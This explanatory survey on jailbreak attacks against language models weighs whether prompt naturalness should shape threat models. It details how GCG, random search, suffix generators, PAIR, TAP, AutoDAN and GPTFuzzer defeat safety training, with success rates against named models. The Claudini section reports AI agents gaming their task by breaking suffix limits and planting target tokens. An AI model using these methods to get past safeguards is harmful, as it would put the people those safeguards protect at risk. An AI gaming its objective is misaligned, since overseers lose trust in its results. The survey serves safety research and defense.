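# Whether the naturalness of adversarial prompts should change how we model jailbreak threats

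## What makes a jailbreak prompt natural or unnatural

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it should refuse. Fluent jailbreak prompts read as ordinary language, whether a person or a machine wrote them, such as a story that needs the forbidden detail or an appeal to expertise. Unreadable prompts, which researchers also call gibberish, contain a string of tokens (the words, word fragments and symbols that a language model builds text from) that no person would write, and they usually come from a numerical search. A prompt's naturalness is where it falls on the scale from unreadable to fluent. How much naturalness should influence which attacks developers defend against is an open question.

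Developers add refusal to a model after it has learned to continue text of all kinds. They commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model's behavior. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used collection of harmful test requests, describes the usual result, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Safety training works well on average, but attackers look for the exceptions. Developers also place defenses around the model. A content classifier blocks text based on what it asks for or contains, and a fluency filter blocks text that is statistically unlike ordinary language. OpenAI, for example, combines trained refusals, safety classifiers and offline detection of abuse.

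### The parts of a threat model

A threat model, a term from computer security, states an attacker's goal, access and resources, and the limits the attacker must respect. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the official taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from NIST, the US standards agency. For jailbreaks, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete example of a threat model. Its attacker wants harmful answers to 300 requests from HarmBench. The attacker may read the model's weights, but sends one message and gets one reply, and cannot remove the developer's standing instructions or write the beginning of the model's answer. The attacker's computing budget is measured in arithmetic operations. The message must also be fluent, which means that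 every run of eight tokens must look enough like real text, by a standard that admits 99.9% of ordinary writing.

Research on image classifiers usually limits attacks to changes too small for a person to see. Text has no agreed equivalent, but fluency is the main candidate.

Attackers differ in how much access they have to a model. With white-box access, they can see its weights and gradients, the derivatives that show how a small change in the input would change the output. With black-box access, they can see only its answers. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a gray-box setting between the two, where the attacker cannot see the weights but can obtain the probabilities that the model assigns to possible continuations. Companies that serve a model over the internet keep its weights private, which rules out a direct white-box attack, but an attacker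 can still build a prompt against an open model and send it to the closed one. A prompt transfers if it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built against. For instance, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds prompts on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 and tries them on the 13-billion-parameter version.

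An attacker's budget includes the number of tries as well as money and computing time. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that at *p* = 1%, 90 tries raise the chance to about 60%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 requests, in their original wording, to the smaller Llama 2 chat model and sampled 50 answers to each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, with a similar though not identical judge. Many of the 160 requests were barely harmful, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, so the 83% figure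 exaggerates the danger. Even so, repeating plain requests, which are as natural as text can be, came close to matching the best of the elaborate methods.

### How researchers measure success

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, according to a judge. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. With *n* requests, up to *K* answers to each, and *J* = 1 when the judge accepts answer *y<sub>it</sub>* to request *q<sub>i</sub>*, the rate is

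$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\right].$$

Early studies used a very crude judge that counted an answer as a success if it lacked stock refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with judges of this type, the length of the answer alone can change the success rate by up to 30%. Later judges are language models, some of which follow a written rubric.

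An attack's measured success rate can vary enormously with how the answers are scored. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each, and scored the answers by keyword matching, with a trained classifier, and with a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. Translating the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching and 2.7% of the time by the language model's rating. Much of the gap came from misunderstood requests. Of 50 answers that the team inspected from one model, Vicuna, 31 simply translated the request back into English.

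The same experiment shows that the choice of judge can determine which kind of prompt looks stronger. One of the eight attacks was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known method for finding unreadable adversarial suffixes, strings that the attacker appends to a harmful request to make the model comply. Another used persuasion techniques to rewrite requests as fluent prompts. Under keyword matching, their average success rates across the three models were similar, at 66% for GCG and 62% for persuasion. Under the classifier, GCG led by 21% to 7%, while under the rubric, persuasion led by 53% to 27%. The comparison is unequal because the persuasion attack had five tries per request and GCG had one final answer, but the number of tries was the same under all three judges and the order still reversed.

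*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common automatic judges with human labels, and the best agreed with people on 92.3% of a mixed set of 400 answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges did little better than chance against 6,642 human labels. The samples explain part of the disagreement. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covered only answers that a first automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. Mu found a milder version of the same effect. On a second set without refusals, only 64.7% of the successes that one popular judge reported were real. Judges therefore do worst on the answers that determine a success rate. A common remedy is to add more judges. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested Anthropic's models with 7,826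 harmful requests, counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. But judges on a panel can make the same mistake, and in *A Coin Flip for Safety* they were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong.

Errors of this kind would be harmless to a comparison if they fell equally on all attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, then for one answer per request the expected measured rate is

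$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose two attacks each succeed 20% of the time, and a judge correctly labels 90% of those successes. If the judge also counts 5% of one attack's failures as successes and 20% of the other's, the measured success rates are 22% and 34%. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that unreadable suffixes cause this kind of error, because a confused model may produce nonsense that sounds harmful. The evidence for this is thin. In one test in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a judge was best at separating harmful from harmless answers when ordinary GCG had produced them, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was worst, at 0.48, for a variant of GCG that uses a judge's scores in its search. Both attacks use unreadable suffixes, so searching against a judge may distort the measurement more than unreadable text does.

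### Appearance, production and access

Discussions of "natural" and "unnatural" attacks tend to conflate three properties: how a prompt reads, how someone produced it, and what access producing it required. This is understandable, because GCG is usually contrasted with PAIR, which differs from it in all three. GCG prompts are unreadable, come from optimization, and require white-box access to some model. In PAIR, an attacker model (a language model that writes the attacks) revises a prompt after seeing how the target model (the model under attack) answered the last version. The resulting prompts are fluent and require only black-box access. Comparing GCG with PAIR therefore can't show which property caused the difference in results.

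Other methods have some of these properties without the others. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; unrelated to the genetic method of the same name) uses gradients to write readable text. It chooses one token at a time from left to right, scoring each candidate on how much it raises the probability of the harmful answer and how probable it is as the next token of the prompt. Turbal and colleagues optimized readable text without gradients. They had a second language model propose plausible tokens and kept those that worked best according to the target's output probabilities. Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, needed no access to the target to write their prompts. They fixed the harmful answer in advance and used a model that can fill in text in any order to generate a prompt likely to precede it.

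People can make a request unreadable at sight without optimization, by putting it into a cipher or an encoding such as Base64, which represents data as letters and digits. The Best-of-N attack, one of those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, randomly changes the characters of a request and samples many answers. Its prompts are often only partly readable.

| How the prompt reads | Method of production | Access to the target | Case |
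|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | Optimization with gradients | White-box | GCG |
| Unreadable | Random search over tokens, guided by output probabilities | Gray-box | PRS, as Boreiko and colleagues tested it |
| Partly readable | Random changes to characters | Black-box | Best-of-N |
| Unreadable | A person applies a known code | Black-box | Ciphers, Base64 |
| Fluent | Optimization with gradients | White-box | AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues |
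| Fluent | Optimization with output probabilities | Gray-box | Method of Turbal and colleagues |
| Fluent | An attacker model revises after each answer | Black-box | PAIR |
| Fluent | A separate model fills in the prompt | None while writing | Method of Lüdke and colleagues |
| Fluent | A person writes it | Black-box | Hand-written jailbreaks |

The access column lists the access needed for a direct attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker needs white-box access only to the model used to build the prompt, so a GCG suffix can also work against a closed system.

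Parts of the same prompt can also belong to different rows. A GCG prompt is a plainly worded request followed by gibberish. PRS also wraps the request and its unreadable suffix in a fixed template. A defender who sorts incoming prompts into natural and unnatural has to decide how much gibberish makes a prompt unnatural.

### Perplexity and its limits

The usual way to put a number on how a prompt reads is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. For a text of *L* tokens, where *p*(*t<sub>i</sub>* | *t*<sub><*i*</sub>) is the probability of token *i* given the tokens before it,

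$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})\right) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\frac{1}{p(t_i \mid t_{<i})}\right)^{1/L}.$$

Higher perplexity means the text is less like ordinary language. Four tokens of probability 1/10 each give a perplexity of (10 × 10 × 10 × 10)<sup>1/4</sup> = 10. If one of the four has probability 1/100,000 instead, perplexity rises tenfold to (10 × 10 × 10 × 100,000)<sup>1/4</sup> = 100. The same token among 99 others of probability 1/10 gives a perplexity of only about 11. Because one strange token has so little effect on the perplexity of a long text, some fluency filters score a prompt in short stretches.

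Low perplexity is only a proxy for readability, since unreadable text can also score well. Text that is easy for a native speaker to read can score badly because the scoring model was trained on little similar text. Boreiko and colleagues built a simple model from counts of neighboring token pairs in a mostly English collection of a trillion tokens. At their chosen cutoff, it rejected 0.3% of HarmBench requests in English, 26.3% of the same requests in Spanish and 68.7% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean.

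Meaningless text can also have fairly low perplexity. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) compares GCG with a related method called ATLA. Both produce meaningless suffixes, but ATLA's have lower perplexity because they consist largely of formatting tokens, which are common in training data. An attacker can also aim for low perplexity directly. The prompts of Zhu and colleagues had lower perplexity than typical harmless user messages, so text with low perplexity was not necessarily written by a person.

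### Four questions about naturalness

Whether naturalness belongs in a threat model depends partly on whether defenders can detect unreadable prompts more easily than fluent ones, and on how much doing so would disrupt ordinary users. It also depends on whether naturalness affects how well prompts transfer between models, since most attackers cannot see the weights of the systems they most want to break. The other considerations are which kind of prompt real attackers use, which may have little to do with what researchers publish, and whether a model that withstands one kind will also withstand the other.

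The answers could change what developers test. If filters that need little compute stop unreadable prompts, the prompts rarely transfer and nobody uses them, a developer might reasonably spend the testing budget on fluent attacks. But if robustness to fluent attacks is weak evidence of robustness to unreadable ones, that choice leaves a gap that an attacker could find later. Developers already base public statements on such tests. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, based on offline tests and on internal and external attempts to break it. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How well such figures hold for prompts unlike those in the test set depends on how far robustness to one kind of prompt carries over to another.

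## How optimization produces unreadable prompts

Before 2023, people wrote most working jailbreaks by hand, and researchers had little success finding them by automatic search. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then introduced GCG, an automatic search method that succeeded. Most later research on unreadable prompts extends GCG or uses it as a baseline. For example, *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps GCG's basic method but replaces one long search with several short ones.

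### The token-forcing loss

An optimizer needs a number that it can improve gradually. A judge's verdict on an answer is a poor choice, because a plain "no" gives no hint about which change to the prompt would help. GCG uses a substitute. The attacker picks an opening line in which the model agrees to the request and restates it, then looks for the suffix that makes this opening most probable. If *x* is the whole prompt and *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y<sub>H</sub>* are the tokens of the opening, the quantity to minimize is

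$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Researchers call this the token-forcing loss. It works because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. Zou and colleagues considered forcing a complete harmful answer, but a request has many possible harmful answers, and fixing one would tie the suffix to that request. If they forced only the first word, a suffix could get the model to agree by changing the subject, for instance by telling it to forget the request and tell a joke. Making the model also restate the request keeps it on topic.

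### Searching over tokens

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can adjust each pixel by a tiny amount in the direction the gradient indicates. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can only change a prompt by replacing whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>45</sup> possible ten-token suffixes. Replacing just one token in a given suffix allows about 320,000 alternatives, and checking each one requires running the model.

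GCG uses gradients to decide which alternatives to check. A language model can represent the token at position *i* as a list **e**<sub>*i*</sub> with one entry per vocabulary item, where the entry for the actual token is 1 and all others are 0. Only zeros and ones correspond to real text, but the loss is a smooth function of these entries, so it has a derivative with respect to each. Replacing token *a* with token *v* then changes the loss by approximately

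$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{i,v}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{i,a}}.$$

One gradient computation gives this estimate for all 320,000 replacements. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. GCG therefore uses them only to shortlist replacements for each position. It then runs the model on a random sample from the shortlists, keeps the replacement with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process from the new suffix.

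An earlier method, AutoPrompt, was almost the same but chose the position to change before looking at replacements. GCG considers replacements at all positions at once, which made a large difference. In Zou and colleagues' hardest test, the model had to output an exact harmful string. GCG achieved this for 88% of strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. When any harmful answer to a request counted, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests for Vicuna and 56% for Llama 2.

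The attacker can also look for a universal suffix, one that works on many requests, by minimizing the total loss over several requests. Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of those for Vicuna and 84% for Llama 2. On Llama 2, the shared suffix did better than suffixes tailored to individual requests. Some suffixes also worked on closed models that were not used in the search.

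### Why the suffixes are unreadable

The loss measures the probability of the model's answer, not of the suffix. An English sentence and a jumble of word fragments therefore score equally if they make the answer's opening line equally likely. Since jumbles vastly outnumber sentences, the search nearly always ends at a jumble. An attacker who wants readable text has to add a readability term to the loss, as Zhu and colleagues did with AutoDAN.

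On this account, unreadability is a side effect of the search. Liao and Sun (2024) suggest in *AmpleGCG* that it also helps the attacker, because gibberish appears so rarely in real conversations that ordinary safety training gives a model little practice in refusing it. The two explanations are compatible, but an attacker loses little by giving up unreadability if it is only a side effect, and more if it also helps the attack.

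Liao and Sun also found that the loss does not reliably predict whether a suffix will succeed. Suppose the opening line has ten tokens. The loss is about 1.05 if each token has a probability of 0.9, but also if the first has a probability of 0.35 and the other nine are certain. A model that always outputs the most probable token will comply in the first case, but may well begin with a refusal in the second. Once it does, the rest of its answer tends to stay safe. Liao and Sun saw this pattern in suffixes that had a low loss but failed.

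Testing all the candidates that GCG tried during its search, instead of only the one with the lowest loss, raised the share of 30 requests with at least one successful suffix from 20% to 77% on Llama 2. The comparison is uneven because it replaces one attempt per request with many thousands. But it shows that working gibberish is abundant. For each request that succeeded on Llama 2, the search had passed through more than 12,000 working suffixes on average, too many for a defender to block one by one.

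*TACS* (2026) describes the same mismatch as a form of reward hacking, in which the search gets better at lowering the loss without getting better at jailbreaking. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that GCG succeeds less often on larger models, which suggests that the search also gets harder as models grow.

### Random search without gradients

Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, but Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) showed in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that an attacker can optimize a suffix using only the model's output probabilities. Their method randomly changes a few neighboring tokens of the suffix, then checks the probability that the model's reply will begin with a chosen word of agreement. It keeps the change if that probability has risen; otherwise it discards the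 change and tries another.

Boreiko and colleagues tested this method under the name PRS. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote its template of readable instructions by hand and adapted it for some models. To save effort, they started the search on hard requests from a suffix that had worked on an easier one. The table gives success rates on 50 requests, judged by GPT-4, with several tries allowed.

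| Target model | Template alone | Template and random search | Search started from an earlier suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma, 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with its own template | 72% | – | 100% |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo the template alone reached 100%, so the gibberish added nothing. On the Llama models the template alone never worked, but it may still have contributed, because the search always had it to build on. *Claudini* (2026), which compares 33 optimization methods with equal compute, tested random search without its template on forcing models to output arbitrary tokens. Random search ended with an average loss of 12.3, against 4.4 for GCG. Forcing a random sequence is much harder than forcing one word of agreement, so this result understates what random search can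 do in a jailbreak. Still, it suggests that much of the attack's strength comes from the readable part of the prompt.

Random search requires a provider to reveal output probabilities. OpenAI began offering them in December 2023. They varied when the same query was repeated, which made the search less efficient but did not stop it. Anthropic did not offer them, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not search on Claude directly. They reused suffixes found on GPT-4 or used a feature that let users write the beginning of Claude's answer. With that feature and no search, the readable template reached a 100% success rate on every Claude model they tried, although Claude 2.1 took up to 100 tries and the judge wrongly accepted some of its answers.

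### Training a model to write suffixes

GCG starts a new search for each request. In Liao and Sun's experiments, this took more than an hour per request on Llama 2. Their alternative, AmpleGCG, does most of the computation in advance. They ran GCG on several hundred requests, kept the suffixes that worked, and trained a language model on them to produce a suitable suffix for a given request.

With 200 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG found at least one that worked on Llama 2 for 99% of 100 new requests. These included 56 chosen because GCG had failed on them even with all its candidates. Generating 200 suffixes took about four seconds, and on average only 11 of them worked. The method's strength is that it produces many attempts quickly, which matters less against a provider that limits or monitors repeated attempts.

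Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) made the generator much smaller in *SALSA*. They trained it on 1,686 GCG suffixes published by other researchers, and its output does not depend on the request. Preparing an attack on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model took 367 seconds per request with GCG, 3.5 seconds with an improved version of AmpleGCG and 0.04 seconds with SALSA. With 100 tries per request, SALSA succeeded on 96% of requests, although none of the training suffixes came from that model. With a single try, it succeeded on 5%. On GPT-4o, it succeeded on 45% with 100 tries.

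A person with such a generator needs neither gradients nor the hardware to compute them, because someone else has already done the optimization. But the generator can only reproduce patterns in the suffixes it was trained on. About three quarters of SALSA's training suffixes came from a single source model. Rajput and Subramanyam expect that developers' changes to safety training will require collecting new ones.

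### What a suffix does inside the model

SALSA's training suffixes came from *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), in which Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif studied why some suffixes work on far more requests than others. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, optimizing each on a single request. They then tried each suffix on 741 harmful requests, for a total of nearly 900,000 prompts. They also made 100 suffixes each for Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) to check their main results.

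Most of the suffixes for Gemma worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%, although the search used only one request. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* also reports that suffixes optimized for one request on one model often work more widely.

To find the cause, Ben-Tov and colleagues studied attention, the step in which a language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. A few fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's answer mark the change of speaker. When the team blocked attention from the suffix to these marker tokens, nearly all of the successful jailbreaks they tested failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text had much less effect. They also copied the attention output at the marker tokens from a successful prompt into a failed one, and in most of 300 pairs,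 the failed prompt then succeeded. The suffix therefore works mostly through its influence on these few tokens.

They measured that influence with a dominance score. At the last marker token, the attention output in a given layer is a vector *Y*, the sum of contributions *Y<sub>i</sub>* from that token and all the tokens before it. The dominance of a set of tokens *T*, such as the suffix, is

$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} Y_i\right)\cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}.$$

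The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, so *D<sub>T</sub>* is roughly the share of the output that *T* supplies. Successful GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other suffixes, including ordinary sentences, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak. In some layers the suffix supplied nearly the whole output and the harmful request almost none of it. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. It may explain why the model doesn't refuse, since little information about the request's harmfulness reaches the point where the model starts to answer.

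More universal suffixes hijacked more strongly, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes in the layer where the relationship was clearest. The correlation persisted among prompts that the model had refused, so it was not merely a by-product of success. In a stronger test, the team added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the suffix to the marker tokens. The average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 and from 35% to 39% on Qwen.

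In the same study, weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's message to the marker tokens cut the success rate of a set of prompts from 60% to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on general ability tests fell by about two percentage points at most. The suffixes predated the defense, so the result doesn't show how well it would hold up against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense.

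Unreadable suffixes thus hijacked attention in a way that the fluent text in the study mostly did not. The difference may be one of degree, since hand-written jailbreaks also hijacked attention to some extent, and GCG produced more universal suffixes when it started from one of them. The study also covered only GCG and fairly small models.

### AI agents that improve the attacks

Until recently, people designed each new variant of GCG. *Claudini* gave the job to AI agents. Each agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in most runs, received the code and results of 33 existing methods and a program for testing new ones. In each round, it studied the earlier results, wrote a new optimization algorithm to search for jailbreak prompts, and tested it within a fixed computing budget. The agent did not write any prompts itself.

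The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights that classifies content. It reads a safety policy and a message, then reasons about whether the policy allows the message. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack succeeded if the model classified the request as harmless. The best earlier method succeeded on 48% of the requests. In two independent runs, the agent's best algorithms reached 75% and 80%.

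The gap between 48% and 80% amounts to 13 of the 40 requests. The researchers also picked each run's best algorithm by its score on these same requests, which tends to inflate the result, though they chose the best earlier method the same way. One line in the paper's appendix gives 40% instead of 75% for the first run's algorithm. The second run's 80% has no such conflict, and its algorithm also had a much lower loss on the test requests than the earlier methods.

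In the second experiment, agents developed algorithms for making three small models output random sequences of tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a method can do well only by optimizing well. The researchers then used the algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that the model reads for someone else. An attack succeeded if the model output one harmless word instead of answering the user's request. The best algorithms succeeded in all 50 cases, while the best earlier method reached 82%, even after its settings were tuned automatically.

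The algorithm carried over from the small models to Meta-SecAlign, but the suffixes came from new searches that used the 70-billion-parameter model's own weights. The result also complicates the finding that GCG gets weaker as models grow. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, the best algorithm reached 92%, less than on the larger model, but the attacks on the larger model were allowed ten times as much computation. Increasing a model's size may do more to increase the computation an attack needs than to prevent the attack.

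Many suffixes optimized against Meta-SecAlign contained fragments that resemble human instructions, such as a request to include the target word, while those optimized against the safeguard model were largely unreadable mixtures of scripts and code. Neither objective had a fluency term, so a suffix's readability depends partly on the target model and on what the attacker wants it to output.

The agents mostly combined existing methods and adjusted their settings. Their few new ideas were ways to escape when a search got stuck. Without access to the library of earlier methods, Claude's best loss on the random-token task was 2.12 instead of 0.12. The agents also sometimes cheated. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and starting new searches from earlier solutions. This lowered the loss on the training request but did not help on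 new ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found that it could put the target tokens into the starting suffix, and the researchers told it to stop.

### Access, cost and skill

All of Claudini's attacks assume white-box access, and the best-defended commercial models keep their weights private, so the researchers see limited potential for serious misuse. Private weights are incomplete protection when a company puts a classifier with public weights in front of the model. An attacker could then optimize against a copy of the classifier, although the resulting prompt would still have to get an answer from the model behind it. The attacks on Meta-SecAlign also supplied tokens to the model directly. Some of the suffixes may split into different tokens when written out as text, so an attacker who can only type might get a different result.

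The computing budget was modest. Each attack on the safeguard model could use 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> arithmetic operations, which would take an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip from 2020, at least a quarter of an hour. Developing the algorithms took more resources, but was still within reach of a small team. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions costing $20 to $200, and each run used five A100s. In the random-token task, a GPT-5.5 experiment took about 19 minutes on average, so 100 experiments would take about 32 hours, or 160 hours of chip time across the five A100s.

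Skill is also becoming less of a barrier. In 2023, improving on GCG required an understanding of discrete optimization. An agent can now do much of that work, though the Claudini team still had to watch for cheating and restart a run. The team published the resulting algorithms, so others can use them without repeating the process. In *Heads of Security* (2026), the developers of a defense against prompt injection had GPT-5.6 Sol run a Claudini loop against their own system, with full access to its weights. The attack that eventually succeeded descended from one of Claudini's published algorithms.

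## How automated methods produce fluent prompts

GCG's objective ignores readability, so methods for fluent prompts must achieve it another way. Some have a language model write the whole prompt, which makes the text fluent by default. Others start from jailbreaks that people wrote and change them in ways that keep the sentences intact. A method can also keep GCG's style of optimization but penalize unlikely text or exclude it from the candidates.

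### Attacker models that revise prompts

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, in which one language model attacks another with only black-box access. The attacker model receives a harmful request and instructions to make the target answer it. The instructions come in three versions, built around logical argument, appeals to authority and role-play. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. If it failed, the attacker model receives the answer and the verdict, writes down what to improve, and tries again. It has the whole history of the attempt to work from, but each prompt starts a new conversation with the target.

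PAIR normally runs 30 of these attempts in parallel with up to three prompts in each, or at most 90 queries per request. In a test on 100 harmful requests with Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of requests, Google's Gemini Pro on 73%, GPT-3.5 on 51% and GPT-4 on 48%, but Llama 2 on only 4% and two early Claude models on at most 3%. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 24 queries on average, whereas GCG used about 256,000 queries per request. This comparison somewhat exaggerates PAIR's advantage, because GCG sends its queries to a model on the attacker's own hardware, where nobody can limit or monitor them.

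These figures also depend on the judge, a safety classifier called Llama Guard. On 100 answers labeled by people, it counted 7% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 47% of successful ones. When the judge misses a success, PAIR keeps searching, so the query counts may be too high.

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP; Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR by exploring several revisions at once. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of each current prompt. An evaluator model discards those that have drifted from the original request, which reduces the number of queries to the target model. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. The process stops at the first success or after ten rounds.

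On 50 requests, TAP succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-4 with an average of 29 queries, compared with 60% and 40 queries for PAIR. On GPT-4o it reached 94% with 16 queries. Claude 3 Opus was harder to jailbreak, at 60% with 116 queries, and on Llama 2 TAP did no better than 4%. GPT-4 both guided the search and judged the final answers, which could reward prompts that exploit GPT-4's mistakes in judging. However, Mehrotra and colleagues got similar results when they judged the answers themselves.

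The TAP paper also tests the method with parts removed to see what each contributes. On GPT-4 Turbo, the full version succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. When the attacker model wrote one variation at a time instead of four, success fell to 48%, even with up to 40 repetitions to compensate. PAIR scored 44% on the same model, so branching into several variations seems to account for most of TAP's lead. Without the check for off-topic prompts, success fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose to 55. The check improves success because off-topic prompts can otherwise take up all ten places for prompts kept for the next round.

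### Genetic search over existing prompts

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and combines and alters the best ones to make the next generation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied this method to jailbreaks in *AutoDAN* (not the gradient method of the same name).

The search starts from a role-play jailbreak that a person wrote. A language model rewrites it many times to create the first population. The score of each prompt is the negative of its token-forcing loss, so the method needs the target's output probabilities, although it needs no gradients. The best prompts pass unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm picks parents for the others at random, with the chance of picking prompt *i* given by

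$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}},$$

where *S<sub>i</sub>* is the prompt's score. A prompt with a loss lower by 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent. Parents exchange sentences, and a language model rewords some of the results. The algorithm also scores individual words by the average score of the prompts that contain them, and replaces words in other prompts with higher-scoring near-synonyms.

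No step in this process measures fluency. The prompts stay readable because the search starts from readable text and each change swaps one sentence for another or one word for a similar one. On Llama 2, the prompts' average perplexity was 54, against 1,028 for GCG. The original hand-written prompt had a perplexity of 23, so the search reduced fluency somewhat.

AutoDAN succeeded on 66% of 520 requests to Llama 2, as judged by a language model, compared with 43% for GCG and 3% for the hand-written prompt alone. A basic genetic algorithm that started from an ordinary instruction of similar length reached 28%. Starting from the hand-written jailbreak instead raised this to 42%, adding rewording by a language model raised it to 58%, and adding the word-level search raised it to 66%. The hand-written jailbreak thus gave the search a better start, but most of the success came from the search itself.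 The experiments ran Llama 2 without a developer's standing instructions, and Liu and colleagues report that their method does poorly when those instructions are strong.

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for output probabilities by using only the target's answers as feedback, so black-box access is enough. The method borrows from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs until one breaks it. It starts with 77 human-written templates, each describing a scenario and leaving a blank for the harmful request. In each round, the program selects a template and has ChatGPT write a new one in the same style, merge it with another, add text at the start, shorten it or rephrase it. If a trained classifier labels the target's answer as compliant, the program adds the new template to the pool.

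The program has to balance reusing templates that have worked against trying neglected ones. A standard score for this kind of choice is

$$\bar{r} + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}},$$

where *r̄* is the template's average reward so far, *n* the number of times the program has selected it, *N* the number of rounds and *c* a constant that sets how much to explore. GPTFuzzer uses a version of this score in a tree search, with a penalty for staying too long with one line of descendants. On Llama 2, the best template from this search worked on 60% of 100 requests, compared with 37% when the program chose templates at random.

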